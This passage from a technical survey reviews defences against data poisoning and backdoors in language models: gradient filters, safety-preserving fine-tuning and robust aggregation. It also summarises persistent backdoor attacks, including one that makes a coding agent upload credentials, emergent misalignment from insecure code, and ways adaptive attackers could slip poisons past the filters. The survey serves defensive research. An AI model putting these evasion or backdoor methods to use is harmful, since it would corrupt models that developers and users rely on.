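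The older filter by Wu and colleagues made the opposite mistake on WebQA, discarding no clean samples but missing 35 to 39 poisoned ones. The backdoors still failed every time, so GradSentry's perfect recall gave no extra protection at this share of poison. GradSentry had a clearer advantage when more than half the data was poisoned, with an average F1 of 98.8%, compared with 50% or less for the older filter.

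The 16 combinations tested are less varied than they seem. The four attacks use different triggers, but they all teach the model to output the same sentence, and GradSentry measures the gradient at the output. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the tests with full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's parameters instead of training a small add-on. Recall and F1 were identical, as expected, because the filter examines the same data with the same original model before either kind of training begins.

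GradSentry was also tested on six other language models, and poisons scored higher than clean samples in all six. The best threshold varied from about 0.70 to 0.80, so a developer can't simply copy a threshold from one model to another.

### An adaptive attack that kept the malicious sentence

For the adaptive test, Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how GradSentry computes its scores, which layer it uses and how it sets the threshold. The attacker keeps the trigger and the invitation to click but tries to dilute their effect on the gradient in two ways:

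1. Before each poisoned question, the attacker adds ordinary sentences that ask for a careful and accurate response.
2. In the answer, the attacker puts the first 50% or 70% of the correct text before the invitation.

The filter still found every poisoned example, and the backdoor's success rate again fell to zero on all four datasets. Ranges in the table cover either the four ordinary attacks or the two versions of the adaptive attack.

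| Dataset | F1, ordinary attacks | F1, adaptive attack | Adaptive backdoor success without the filter | Clean samples kept when there are no poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 69.7–73.4% | 72.0–72.6% | 65.9–98.1% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.8–99.9% | 99.8–99.9% | over 99% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 99.6–99.7% | 99.7% | over 99% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 97.4–97.7% | 97.6–97.8% | over 99% | 99.4% |

Clean samples in WebQA have a wider range of scores, and some overlap with the poisons even under ordinary attacks, so the dataset's low F1 is not a result of the adaptive attack.

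This attacker knew a lot about the filter but made little use of that knowledge. If the loss counts only the answer, extra sentences in the question affect G only through the representations hₜ. They don't remove the terms the malicious sentence adds.

The second change may not dilute anything. Zhao and colleagues follow the attack recipe of Wu and colleagues, which already attaches the malicious sentence to the full correct answer. Keeping only 50% or 70% of that answer leaves less ordinary text in the sample than the original recipe does.

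In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues conclude that any change that keeps the backdoor effective also keeps its gradient signature. This goes well beyond their evidence. At the end of the same appendix, they limit the claim to the dilution attacks they tested and describe a stronger attacker who would search directly for poisons with low spectral entropy. Such a search would be difficult because text is discrete and the attacker would have to compute a new gradient and decomposition for each candidate. They leave this search to future work.

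### What an independent test would vary

An attacker may not need that search. Wu and colleagues mention backdoors that make a model give a specific wrong answer, and a wrong name can be as short as the right one. By the limit above, an answer of eight tokens or fewer can't score more than 0.75 if the loss counts only the answer. The best threshold for FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, was about 0.76, so with that loss, a poison that replaces one short name with another would pass the filter, whatever its trigger. This is a prediction from the formula, and it would be easy to test.

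Longer clean answers would also test whether GradSentry mainly responds to length. Developers often fine-tune models on essays, computer code or conversations, where a clean answer may have hundreds of tokens. If the scores mainly depend on length, GradSentry could discard much of this data or lose the gap between clean and poisoned samples. If samples score high because they teach two things, the gap should remain when clean and poisoned answers are equally long.

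An attacker could also target the threshold, because GradSentry calculates it from a distribution that includes the attacker's samples. The attacker could add harmless decoys that score higher than the poisons, giving the curve three peaks. If the curve's lowest point then fell between the poisons and the decoys, the filter would discard the decoys and keep the poisons. Whether this works depends on how many decoys the attacker can add and how clearly the peaks separate.

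### P-Trojan: aligning a backdoor with clean training

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Trojan, an attack that makes a backdoor's gradient resemble a benign one so that the backdoor survives later training. The attacker trains a language model with the backdoor and publishes it for others to download. Users then fine-tune the model on clean data, which tends to erase ordinary backdoors. P-Trojan chooses the trigger so that this fine-tuning helps preserve the backdoor.

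As in gradient matching, a training step that lowers one loss also tends to lower another whose gradient points in a similar direction, so the user's own training can strengthen the backdoor. P-Trojan repeatedly swaps tokens in the trigger and keeps the combination with the highest cosine similarity between the two losses' gradients. To make the search manageable, it computes gradients with respect to the model's last-layer representations instead of all the parameters. The attacker then trains the model on clean examples and examples with the trigger.

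In a test on film reviews, an ordinary trigger of rare tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.20, and P-Trojan's optimised trigger had one of 0.60. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%. In three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, P-Trojan also kept at least 99% of its success after further training on mathematics and programming.

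That further training still included some clean film reviews, though, to stop the models from forgetting the task. When Cui and colleagues left the reviews out when training one model, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. A user who further trains a model only on other tasks may therefore weaken the backdoor without knowing it exists.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, pursued the same goal with a fixed trigger. Their attacker adjusts the model's weights before release, both to strengthen the backdoor and to make its gradient more compatible with clean training. The backdoor makes a programming agent upload a file of credentials when it reads a certain comment in code. After clean fine-tuning, it worked 74% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20% for the unadjusted backdoor. In a 30-billion-parameter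 model, the figures were 37% and 7%.

No one appears to have published a test of a gradient filter on backdoors of this kind. In the scenario Cui and colleagues study, the user's filter would never process the poisons, because the attacker trains the model on them before releasing it. They tried only one detector, which looks for unusual activity inside the finished model. It caught 99% of inputs with the trigger but also flagged 10% of clean ones.

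The question matters if an attacker slips P-Trojan's samples into someone else's training data. They would be harder to detect with a filter that compares gradient directions, because the backdoor's average gradient has a cosine of 0.60 with the clean average, although individual samples could still differ. GradSentry ignores direction, so this alignment alone wouldn't lower its scores. P-Trojan also replaces a one-word verdict on a film with a short refusal, and the longer answer might make the poisoned samples stand out.

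### Adding a second test

A defender who receives a trained model can still test its behaviour. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests for organisations that fine-tune a model together without a central server. Each of 16 participants exchanges adapters, small sets of trained parameters, with three neighbours. The attacker's adapter makes the model refuse any request containing a secret word. In the first test, receivers show an adapter a refusal as an example, measure how often it copies the refusal, and reject it by majority vote if the rate is too high. The second test collects phrases that the adapter tends to produce and checks whether showing it a phrase makes that phrase more likely. If the adapter has memorised the phrase, the likelihood barely changes. In a single run, the attacker knew the first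 test and trained against it, but did not train against the second. The receivers still excluded the adapter in round 5, but when they checked it again in round 15, it passed the first test and failed only the second. An attacker who trained against both tests would be harder to stop, as would one who changed the malicious sentence to evade GradSentry.

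## Comparing language-model gradients with safe or unsafe behaviour

GradSentry measures how evenly a sample's gradient is spread, but a defender can learn little from this about what the sample would teach the model. A defender worried about a particular behaviour, such as answering dangerous requests, can instead compare the sample's gradient with gradients from examples of that behaviour or its opposite.

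The usual setting is a fine-tuning service. A customer uploads a dataset, and the company uses it to fine-tune a model it has already trained to refuse harmful requests. If some of the uploaded examples answer such requests, the model can stop refusing them, even when the prompt contains no trigger.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) present a defence that changes the customer's gradient instead of rejecting data. At each step, it computes a gradient g_user on a batch of the customer's data and a gradient g_align on a batch of safety examples. If their cosine is negative, a step that helps the customer's task would also make the model less safe. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part:

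g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) · g_align

If there is no conflict, g′ equals g_user. In both cases, the training code moves the parameters against g′ + ρ · g_align, where ρ sets the weight of the safety gradient.

Suppose g_align is (0, 1) and g_user is (3, −2). Their sum is (3, −1), and a step against it would raise the safety loss. Their dot product is −2, so SafeGrad adds 2 · (0, 1) to g_user and gets (3, 0). With ρ = 1, the final gradient is (3, 1). A step against this gradient lowers the safety loss, and the first entry, which serves the customer's task, is still 3.

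The safety loss measures how far the model's answers to harmful prompts have moved from those of the original model. It compares the two models' predictions for each token using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gradient is zero at the start, when the models are identical, and becomes nonzero once fine-tuning changes the answers.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, on 1,000 examples from a film-review task, after replacing some of them with harmful questions and answers. The company had 100 safety examples. The table shows the share of 1,000 harmful test prompts that the model answered unsafely after fine-tuning, and its average accuracy on film reviews.

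| Method | 5% harmful data | 15% harmful data | 25% harmful data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

It is hard to tell how much of this protection comes from the projection. With the projection and 20% harmful data, 11.7% of answers were unsafe when the safety loss rewarded written refusals, compared with 4.4% when the loss used the original model's predictions. The main results do not include the loss based on the original model's predictions without the projection.

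The customer's gradient also conflicted little with the safety gradient, so the projection had little to remove. The cosine between them was 0.02 for clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.16, the projection removes a component 16% as long as the customer's gradient and leaves a gradient almost 99% as long as the original. Yi and colleagues also trained with a variant of Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the actual step may not be at a right angle to the safety gradient.

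### Harm that the safety examples do not cover

The harmful training data, safety examples and test prompts in these experiments all came from versions of the BeaverTails collection. The attacker mixed in harmful examples without trying to evade the defence. The results therefore apply to non-adaptive attackers and to harms that the reference covers well.

The formula would not filter out harms that the safety prompts don't cover. Suppose the example has a third entry for such a behaviour, so that g_align is (0, 1, 0). A customer's gradient of (3, 0, −4) has a dot product of zero with g_align, so the formula leaves it unchanged, however harmful the third entry is. FLTrust has the same gap. A backdoor could also get through, because the safety prompts contain no trigger.

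An adaptive attacker would look for harmful examples whose gradients are already nearly perpendicular to the safety gradient. Because the cosines are small, such examples may not be hard to find, but they help the attacker only if training on them still produces the harmful behaviour.

### Giving less weight to answers the model would refuse

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, shrink the gradients of harmful examples but identify those examples by the model's own predictions. For each prompt in a batch, they compare the probability of the customer's answer with that of a standard refusal:

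r = log(probability of the answer / probability of the refusal)

The weight of example i is then

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the batch and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. If τ is 1 and a batch contains a maths problem with r = 2 and a harmful request with r = −1, their weights are 0.95 and 0.05. The training code recomputes the weights at every step.

This works only if the model still tends to refuse. Before offering the model to customers, the company therefore trains it so that small parameter changes barely reduce its loss on harmful answers, which also makes the gradients of those answers small. The company then simulates a step of harmful training and trains the model to still refuse afterwards.

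Nguyen and colleagues tested each part on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 training examples, 80% of them maths problems and 20% harmful. After ordinary training, 23.9% of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe. Training for short harmful gradients reduced this to 13.0%, adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and adding the simulated step reduced it to 1.2%. Accuracy on maths problems was 15.1%, compared with 10.9% after ordinary training.

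The method did much worse when the customer's data was general instructions. In those runs, 24.2% of answers were unsafe, about twice as many as with Lisa, an older defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data. The runs also lasted 100 epochs instead of 20, so the kind of data may not be the only reason.

The main experiments include no attacker who tries to manipulate the weights. Nguyen and colleagues mention NOICE, a published attack that trains a model to refuse harmless requests at first and then answer them anyway. It would be a useful test because its training data contains no harmful requests that the weights could suppress.

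Behaviour that the model never tended to refuse is a more basic problem. If a customer's data pairs ordinary programming questions with insecure code, the model is unlikely to refuse and the ratio is high, so the poisoned examples keep their weight. They may even gain weight, because the weights in each batch add up to 1 and any weight taken from openly harmful examples goes to the others.

### Tracing broad misbehaviour to insecure code

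Betley and co-authors found that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user can also make the model give malicious advice and deceive people in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) test whether gradients connect insecure code to that broader behaviour.

Their method, SimpleLoRIF, has to store a gradient for every training example, so it compresses them heavily. It uses only the last four blocks of layers in the model. For each layer in these blocks, it reduces the gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix by random projection and keeps only the strongest component, uvᵀ, the first term in the decomposition that GradSentry uses. The similarity between a training example and an example of unsafe behaviour is

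s = Σ over layers of (u · u′)(v · v′)

where u′ and v′ belong to the unsafe example. This equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the compressed gradients.

Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from each of two models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by their average similarity to these answers. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. Chance level is 0.5.

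| Model that computed the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 |

The connection was strong in one model and weak in the other, and close to chance in both before the harmful training. A company screening the data before training would have only the original model, so it could not have used these scores to keep the insecure code out. The method is more useful for investigating a model that already misbehaves, though the reference answers still have to suit the model. With harmful answers written by Mistral as the reference, the misaligned Qwen model's gradients gave an AUC of only 0.247, which means secure code usually scored higher than insecure code.

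A high score also doesn't show that removing an example would help. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues tested the effect of removal by retraining. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence from its gradient and the gradients of the model's own good and bad answers. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to nearly 55%. Removing a random 20% made almost no difference.

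The scores identified examples that mattered more, but the remaining ones were still enough to misalign the model. A random 5% of the data had about the same effect as all of it. In an equal mix of good and bad advice, a classifier that reads the text separated the two with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for the gradient method. Gradients are therefore a poor substitute for reading the data when the harm is visible in the text.

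### Filtering a large dataset with unsafe responses as the reference

Before training, Reddy and colleagues also used SimpleLoRIF to filter data that nobody had deliberately poisoned. They had reason to expect harmful examples in such data because of earlier work by He and co-authors, who chose 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe ones. After training on these examples, a model complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

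The new filter used 43,469 unsafe responses from a public safety dataset as its reference. A model with 0.6 billion parameters computed the gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight graphics processors. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples most similar to groups of unsafe responses and trained other models on the rest.

They then attacked the finished models with GCG, a jailbreak that searches for a string of tokens to add after a harmful request so that the model complies. The table gives the attack success rates. The judge in the fourth column is a language model that rated the safety of each example's text.

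| Model | All the data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by the judge | 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues describe the improvement as a reduction of up to 22%. This is the relative drop for the Qwen model, on which the jailbreak's success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. A second jailbreak approaches the harmful subject over several turns of conversation, and the filter lowered its success rates by 3 to 7 points. Accuracy on general, maths and programming tests mostly stayed close to that of models trained on all the data.

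The filter also discarded about 40% of the examples in two collections meant to teach models how to handle harmful requests, twice its overall rate. One discarded example was a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. The score apparently responds to the subject of a request as well as to whether the answer is unsafe. This might explain why removing more data eventually stopped helping. When the researchers removed 40% of Tulu 3, the Llama 1B model's success rate rose back to 39.0%.

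Reddy and colleagues did not test the filter against an attacker who designs training data to pass it. Such an attacker might exploit the compression, because if an example mostly teaches something ordinary and the harmful lesson is a weaker component of its gradient, the similarity score may leave out the harmful component. The researchers also used only one set of unsafe responses and did not test specific behaviours such as flattery. They suggest that users could supply other references, but users would need to know which behaviour to look for.

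### Choosing which output to measure

Even a defender who knows the behaviour has to choose a number to represent it before computing a gradient. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters in data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to something the model does.

The poison test used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. The poisons taught the model to choose a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Other examples had the same trigger in different contexts but kept their correct answers, so searching for the trigger alone would not separate them from the poisons. The backdoor worked 80.9% of the time, and the model was about 94% accurate on questions that should not activate it.

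Li and colleagues ranked the training examples with several methods and counted the poisons among the top 10%. Ranking by gradient norm was no better than guessing, since 8.5% of the selected examples were poisons, compared with 10.5% in a random selection. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, measured long gradients in poisoned clothing images.

The next table shows the same share for two methods that compare each training gradient with the gradient of the model's output. The first uses the finished model, while the second, TracIn, adds up comparisons from several points during training.

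| Output measured | Finished model only | TracIn |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole response | 11.6% | 50.3% |
| Loss on the explanation | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| Score of the answer token | 22.3% | 84.3% |
| Lead of the answer over its closest rival | 19.7% | 74.7% |

The backdoor changes the answer, which is a single token. In a response of 100 tokens, that token would contribute only a hundredth of the average loss, and the explanation would contribute most of the rest. Measuring the answer token directly avoids this dilution. SimpleLoRIF computes gradients over full documents, so it might likewise miss a short harmful passage in a long answer.

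TracIn may have done better because it uses gradients from before the model had learned the backdoor. Once a model gives the poisoned answers confidently, p − e_y is close to zero, so the poisons' gradients contain little information. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest by TracIn on the answer token, then retraining, cut the backdoor's success rate to about 5%.

No single measure suits every poison. In another test, some training examples had correct answers but explanations from other questions. With the finished model, measuring the explanation detected these examples much better than measuring the answer. The attacker in these experiments did not try to mislead the attribution methods, and the defender already knew which output the backdoor changed. Someone who has seen a backdoor operate may know this, but a company screening new data usually won't.

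### Poisons without visible signs

Some poisons give a defender little idea of what to put in the reference. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made datasets of short, ordinary-looking answers that made the trained model favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They filtered out recognisable references to the subject, and the effect carried over between models from different companies.

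The attack largely survived 11 defences applied to the dataset. These included a language model given an exact description of the attack, paraphrasing every answer, and four methods for detecting unusual sentence representations. The language model flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned samples. A classifier trained on real poisoned samples stopped the attack for only one of the four subjects in the model tested.

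None of the 11 defences examined gradients, so the results do not show whether a gradient filter would work. Comparing the training data's gradients with those of dangerous answers probably would not help, since liking a country is not dangerous in the way those answers are. The defender could instead use the gradient for praising the United Kingdom as the reference, but would first have to suspect that the attack involved that country.

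Comparing the samples with one another would not have solved this problem either, because every sample in the main datasets was a poison, so there was no clean majority to compare them with. In smaller tests with mixed data, the attack depended on the share of poisons, not their number, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. So a gradient filter that removed many of the poisons from a mixed dataset could weaken the attack even if it missed some.

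## What the cases share: the limits of comparing gradients with a reference

Screens that compare gradients with other clients' updates, trusted examples or unsafe answers all have to accept honest gradients that differ from the reference. An attacker can exploit this tolerance by making poisoned gradients that fall within it.

### How much an accepted gradient can do in one step

Let a be the gradient of the attacker's loss, as in the analysis of gradient matching. A short step of −ηg changes that loss by about −η(g · a). Suppose the screen accepts any gradient within distance r of a reference g₀. An accepted gradient then has the form g₀ + d, where d is no longer than r. Compared with a step along g₀ itself, the attacker's extra gain is

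η (d · a) ≤ η r ‖a‖

The two sides are equal when d points the same way as a. Screening therefore limits the harm per step, and halving r halves the limit.

The screen can stop an attack completely only if it keeps the attacker's push weaker than the opposing push from clean data. Let b be the length of the component of g₀ that points against a. If a share q of the gradients in a batch are malicious and the others average g₀, the batch average is g₀ + qd, and the attacker's loss can fall only if qr is greater than b.

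But r also has to be large enough for the screen to accept honest gradients. In the earlier example, a million parameters each varied with a standard deviation of 0.001, which puts a typical honest gradient at a distance of about 1 from the honest average. If r is 1 and b is 0.05, an attacker needs just over 5% of the batch. To stop an attacker with 20% of the batch, r would have to be 0.25 or less, and the screen would then reject practically every honest gradient.

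A defender who knows the direction a can set a much tighter limit. If honest variation is spread evenly over all directions, its standard deviation along a is 0.001. A screen that allowed three standard deviations along a would let the same attacker shift the average by at most 0.0006, far less than the 0.05 needed. A reference made from examples of a specific harm has this advantage, but only for the harm the defender chose.

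The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't influence g₀, which is false when the reference comes from other participants. It covers only a single step, so it doesn't apply to attacks that work by reordering ordinary data.

### Small shifts over many rounds

Suppose an attacker shifts one parameter's gradient by 0.1 standard deviations in every round, always in the same direction. In a single round, the shift is hard to distinguish from noise. After T rounds the shifts add up to 0.1T standard deviations, while independent honest noise grows only as √T. Both equal 10 standard deviations after 100 rounds, but after 10,000 rounds the shift is 1,000 and the noise is about 100.

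This sum ignores the loss gradient, which increasingly opposes the shift as the parameter moves away from the minimum. If the loss has curvature μ, a constant shift s moves the parameter until the loss gradient cancels it, at a distance of s/μ from the minimum, leaving an excess loss of s²/(2μ). High curvature therefore limits the damage, which can be large where the loss is nearly flat.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that aggregation rules without memory can't prevent such damage in general. These rules, which include Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, ignore which client sent which gradient in earlier rounds. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the excess loss never falls below a level proportional to qσ²/μ, where q is the malicious share of clients and σ² is the variance of honest gradients.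 They describe eventual divergence in the abstract, but their theorem proves only this remaining error, which grows without limit as μ approaches zero.

An example shows where the error comes from. In every round, the server receives gradients for one parameter, of which 98% are 0, 1% are +10 and 1% are −10. Honest clients may occasionally draw a rare kind of example with a gradient of +10 while an attacker sends −10, in which case the correct average is about 0.1. Or the rare examples may have a gradient of −10 while the attacker sends +10, and the correct average is about −0.1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so a rule without memory gives the same answer and is off by at least 0.1 in one of them. The honest gradients have a standard deviation of about 1, so an attacker with 1% of the clients can cause the shift of 0.1 standard deviations assumed above.

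A server that remembers who sent what can tell the two cases apart. Different honest clients draw the rare example in different rounds, while the attacker's value always comes from the same clients. Karimireddy and colleagues use momentum for this purpose. Each client sends a running average of its gradients:

mₜ = (1 − β) gₜ + β mₜ₋₁

With β = 0.99, this average covers roughly the last 100 gradients. Averaging shrinks independent noise to about 7% of its original standard deviation but leaves a constant shift the same size. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in each gradient therefore becomes 1.4 standard deviations of the averaged noise, or 4.5 with β = 0.999. Attacks such as *A Little Is Enough*, which hide a small shift within the noise of honest gradients, can shift them much less before the change stands out.

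One defence combines momentum with a rule called centred clipping. The server calculates the difference between each client's submission and the previous round's result, clips each difference to a fixed maximum length, and adds the average of the clipped differences to that result. If at most 10% of the clients are malicious, the loss gradient provably shrinks towards zero as training continues. The guarantee for the clipping rule contains a factor of 4,000, which makes it too loose to predict how a particular training run would go.

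In a CIFAR-10 experiment with five malicious clients out of 25, this combination came very close to the accuracy of training without an attack, even under *A Little Is Enough*. That malicious share is twice what the guarantee allows. Momentum also generally helped the older aggregation rules.

The method depends on stable identities. If different clients can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every rule, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker can't keep returning under new names. History is also less useful when a phone takes part only occasionally. Most documents appear in training only once or a few times, so a developer who filters them would probably have to keep records for each website or contributor instead of each document.

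### When honest participants differ

Momentum averages out noise, but it preserves lasting differences between clients. Karimireddy and colleagues assume in their analysis that all honest clients draw from the same data, and they describe data that differs between clients as an open challenge.

A variation on the earlier example shows why no aggregation rule can solve this problem completely. Suppose there are 100 clients and the model has one parameter x. Each client's loss is (x − c)²/2, where c is the best value for its data. For 98 clients c is 0, for one it is 10 and for one it is −10. Either of the last two could be malicious. The best value for the honest clients as a group is about 0.1 if the client at 10 is honest, and about −0.1 if the client at −10 is honest. The gradients are the same in both cases in every round, so even a complete history isn't enough to identify the attacker.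 Any rule must therefore miss the correct value by at least 0.1 in one of the two cases.

More generally, let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. The same construction leaves a squared gradient of about qζ² that training cannot remove. In this example, q is 0.01 and ζ² is about 1. With ten times as many malicious clients and the same ζ², the unavoidable error in x would rise from 0.1 to about 0.32. A trusted dataset of the kind FLTrust uses could help identify the honest client, but only if it included data like that client's unusual data.

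Making the screen stricter doesn't avoid this problem. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an uneven version of MNIST in which one digit made up half the data, another a quarter, and so on. There were no attackers, and each of the 16 clients computed its gradient on a single image. Under Krum and the median, accuracy stopped at 75%, the share of the two most common digits, because the rules treated the gradients of the other digits as outliers. Accuracy was not limited to 75% under centred clipping or the trimmed mean.

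### What an effective attack cannot hide

The limit on harm per step also constrains attackers, because an attack needs enough total effect to change the model's behaviour. One that stays extremely close to the reference may achieve nothing. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to filter image-text datasets.

They let J measure how strongly a trained model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour. The attack succeeds if the poisons raise J by at least κ. To first order, each poison adds its own contribution to this increase. The analysis groups poisons by the pattern z they share, such as a trigger or a false association between two concepts. The contribution of one group is

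I(z) = −p · (ḡ · ∇J)

where p is the share of poisons with the pattern, ḡ their average gradient and ∇J the gradient of J. This contribution can't exceed p ‖ḡ‖ ‖∇J‖. If the error of the first-order approximation is smaller than κ, a successful attack needs at least one pattern whose contribution is positive and large enough. The poisons in that group can't have gradients that cancel out, so they must have something in common.

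The poison gradients may not need much in common, though. In the example used to explain EPIC's finding that effective poisons are isolated, there are 40 poison gradients of equal length, and each pair has a cosine of only 0.09. Their average is still 0.34 times as long as a single gradient, compared with 0.16 for 40 unrelated ones. A filter that compared them in pairs would hardly detect the resemblance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation doesn't guarantee visible differences between poisons and clean data, so they look for such differences by experiment.

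TraceGuard does not compute the victim model's gradients. It uses existing image and text encoders to find each example's ten nearest neighbours among the images and among the captions. From these it calculates six features, which measure, for example:

- whether similar images have similar captions;
- how often a phrase recurs in the dataset;
- whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with those of similar images.

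The filter combines the features into five rankings and finds examples near the top of several of them. The number it removes depends on how clearly the suspicious group stands apart.

To test the link with attack strength, the researchers weakened five attacks without changing the share of poisons. As the attacks became more effective, their features generally moved further from those of clean data. But the most useful feature varied between attacks. For the BadCLIP attack, the best single feature detected only 28% of the poisons at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

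Across 19 attack set-ups, the complete filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean examples. After filtering with TraceGuard, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups.

The adaptive tests give more direct evidence about whether imitation weakens an attack. In them, the attacker knew how TraceGuard worked and altered the poisoned images, varied the wording of the captions, or did both. The table gives averages over three training runs.

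| Attack | Success without the filter | Poisons removed | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++, altered images and four wordings | 8.1% | 1% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav, original | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav, altered images | 3.9% | 75% | 0.8% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

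BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav lost most of their strength when the attacker altered the images to evade the filter. But two alternative wordings hid most of the Text-Guided Backdoor's poisons without clearly weakening it. Its success without the filter varied so much between runs that the increase from 26.5% to 33.9% may be due to chance. These attackers adjusted existing attacks instead of searching for the strongest one that would pass the filter, so the results don't establish how much strength an attack has to lose to evade it.

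### Strong effects without a spectral sign

Even a strong effect may not show up in the quantity a defender measures. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, proposed looking for poisoning in the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. They hoped a backdoor would produce unusually large curvature in the direction of its trigger. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, worked out when this sign disappears.

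His analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts a label from an input's similarity to the training examples, as a model of very wide neural networks. The attacker adds a tight cluster of poisons with the wrong label at distance r from the input they want to control. Similarity fades over a distance ℓ. If the poisons change the prediction by Δf, the main term of the curvature they add is

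(r²/ℓ⁴) · (Δf)²

Moving the cluster from a distance of 0.3ℓ to 0.03ℓ increases the change in the prediction by about 5% but cuts this curvature by a factor of about 90. Similarly, as the share of poisons rose in experiments with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor began to work before the trigger became visible in the Hessian's strongest direction.

Granziol calls such poisons provably undetectable by spectral means, but the proof concerns the input Hessian of the trained model and does not show that a screen of parameter gradients would miss them. A near-copy of the target with the wrong label could have a long parameter gradient, as the last-layer formula for feature collision shows, and a search for near-duplicates might find the cluster. The result is a good reason not to rely on the input Hessian alone.

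He also tested a defence that penalises the model for reacting strongly to small changes in its inputs. A stronger penalty made the backdoor less effective but always reduced accuracy on the test set.

### 250 poisons in a million examples

A filter with low error rates can still remove mostly clean examples when poisons are rare. Suppose a dataset of a million examples contains 250 poisons, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the clean examples. It removes 225 poisons and about 10,000 clean examples, so about 98% of what it removes is clean, and 25 poisons remain. For poisons to make up even half of the removed examples, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.02%.

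At TraceGuard's average rates, only four poisons would remain, but the filter would discard about 54,000 clean examples. These losses may be uneven across sources. When Li and colleagues ran the filter on a clean dataset with equal numbers of examples from four sources, it removed 20% of the data overall, but 41% of one source and only 6% of another. A developer could lose much of an unusual but legitimate source.

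Whether 25 surviving poisons matter depends on the attack. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents failed to install a gibberish backdoor, so 25 would probably be too few. But an attacker who expects the filter could submit 2,500 documents so that 250 survive. At the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document, that would be 4.2 million tokens, or about 0.0016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model. To get the same number of poisons through, an attacker must supply ten times as many if the filter catches 90% of them, and a hundred times as many if it catches 99%.

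This assumes that the filter catches the same share of poisons however many there are, which may be wrong. In the main comparison, TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poisons, though the removal figures imply that they made up only about 0.3% of the data. In a separate test on resampled datasets, it removed 10% of each dataset but found no poisons at any of the four poison rates below 5%. At a rate of 20%, it found them all.

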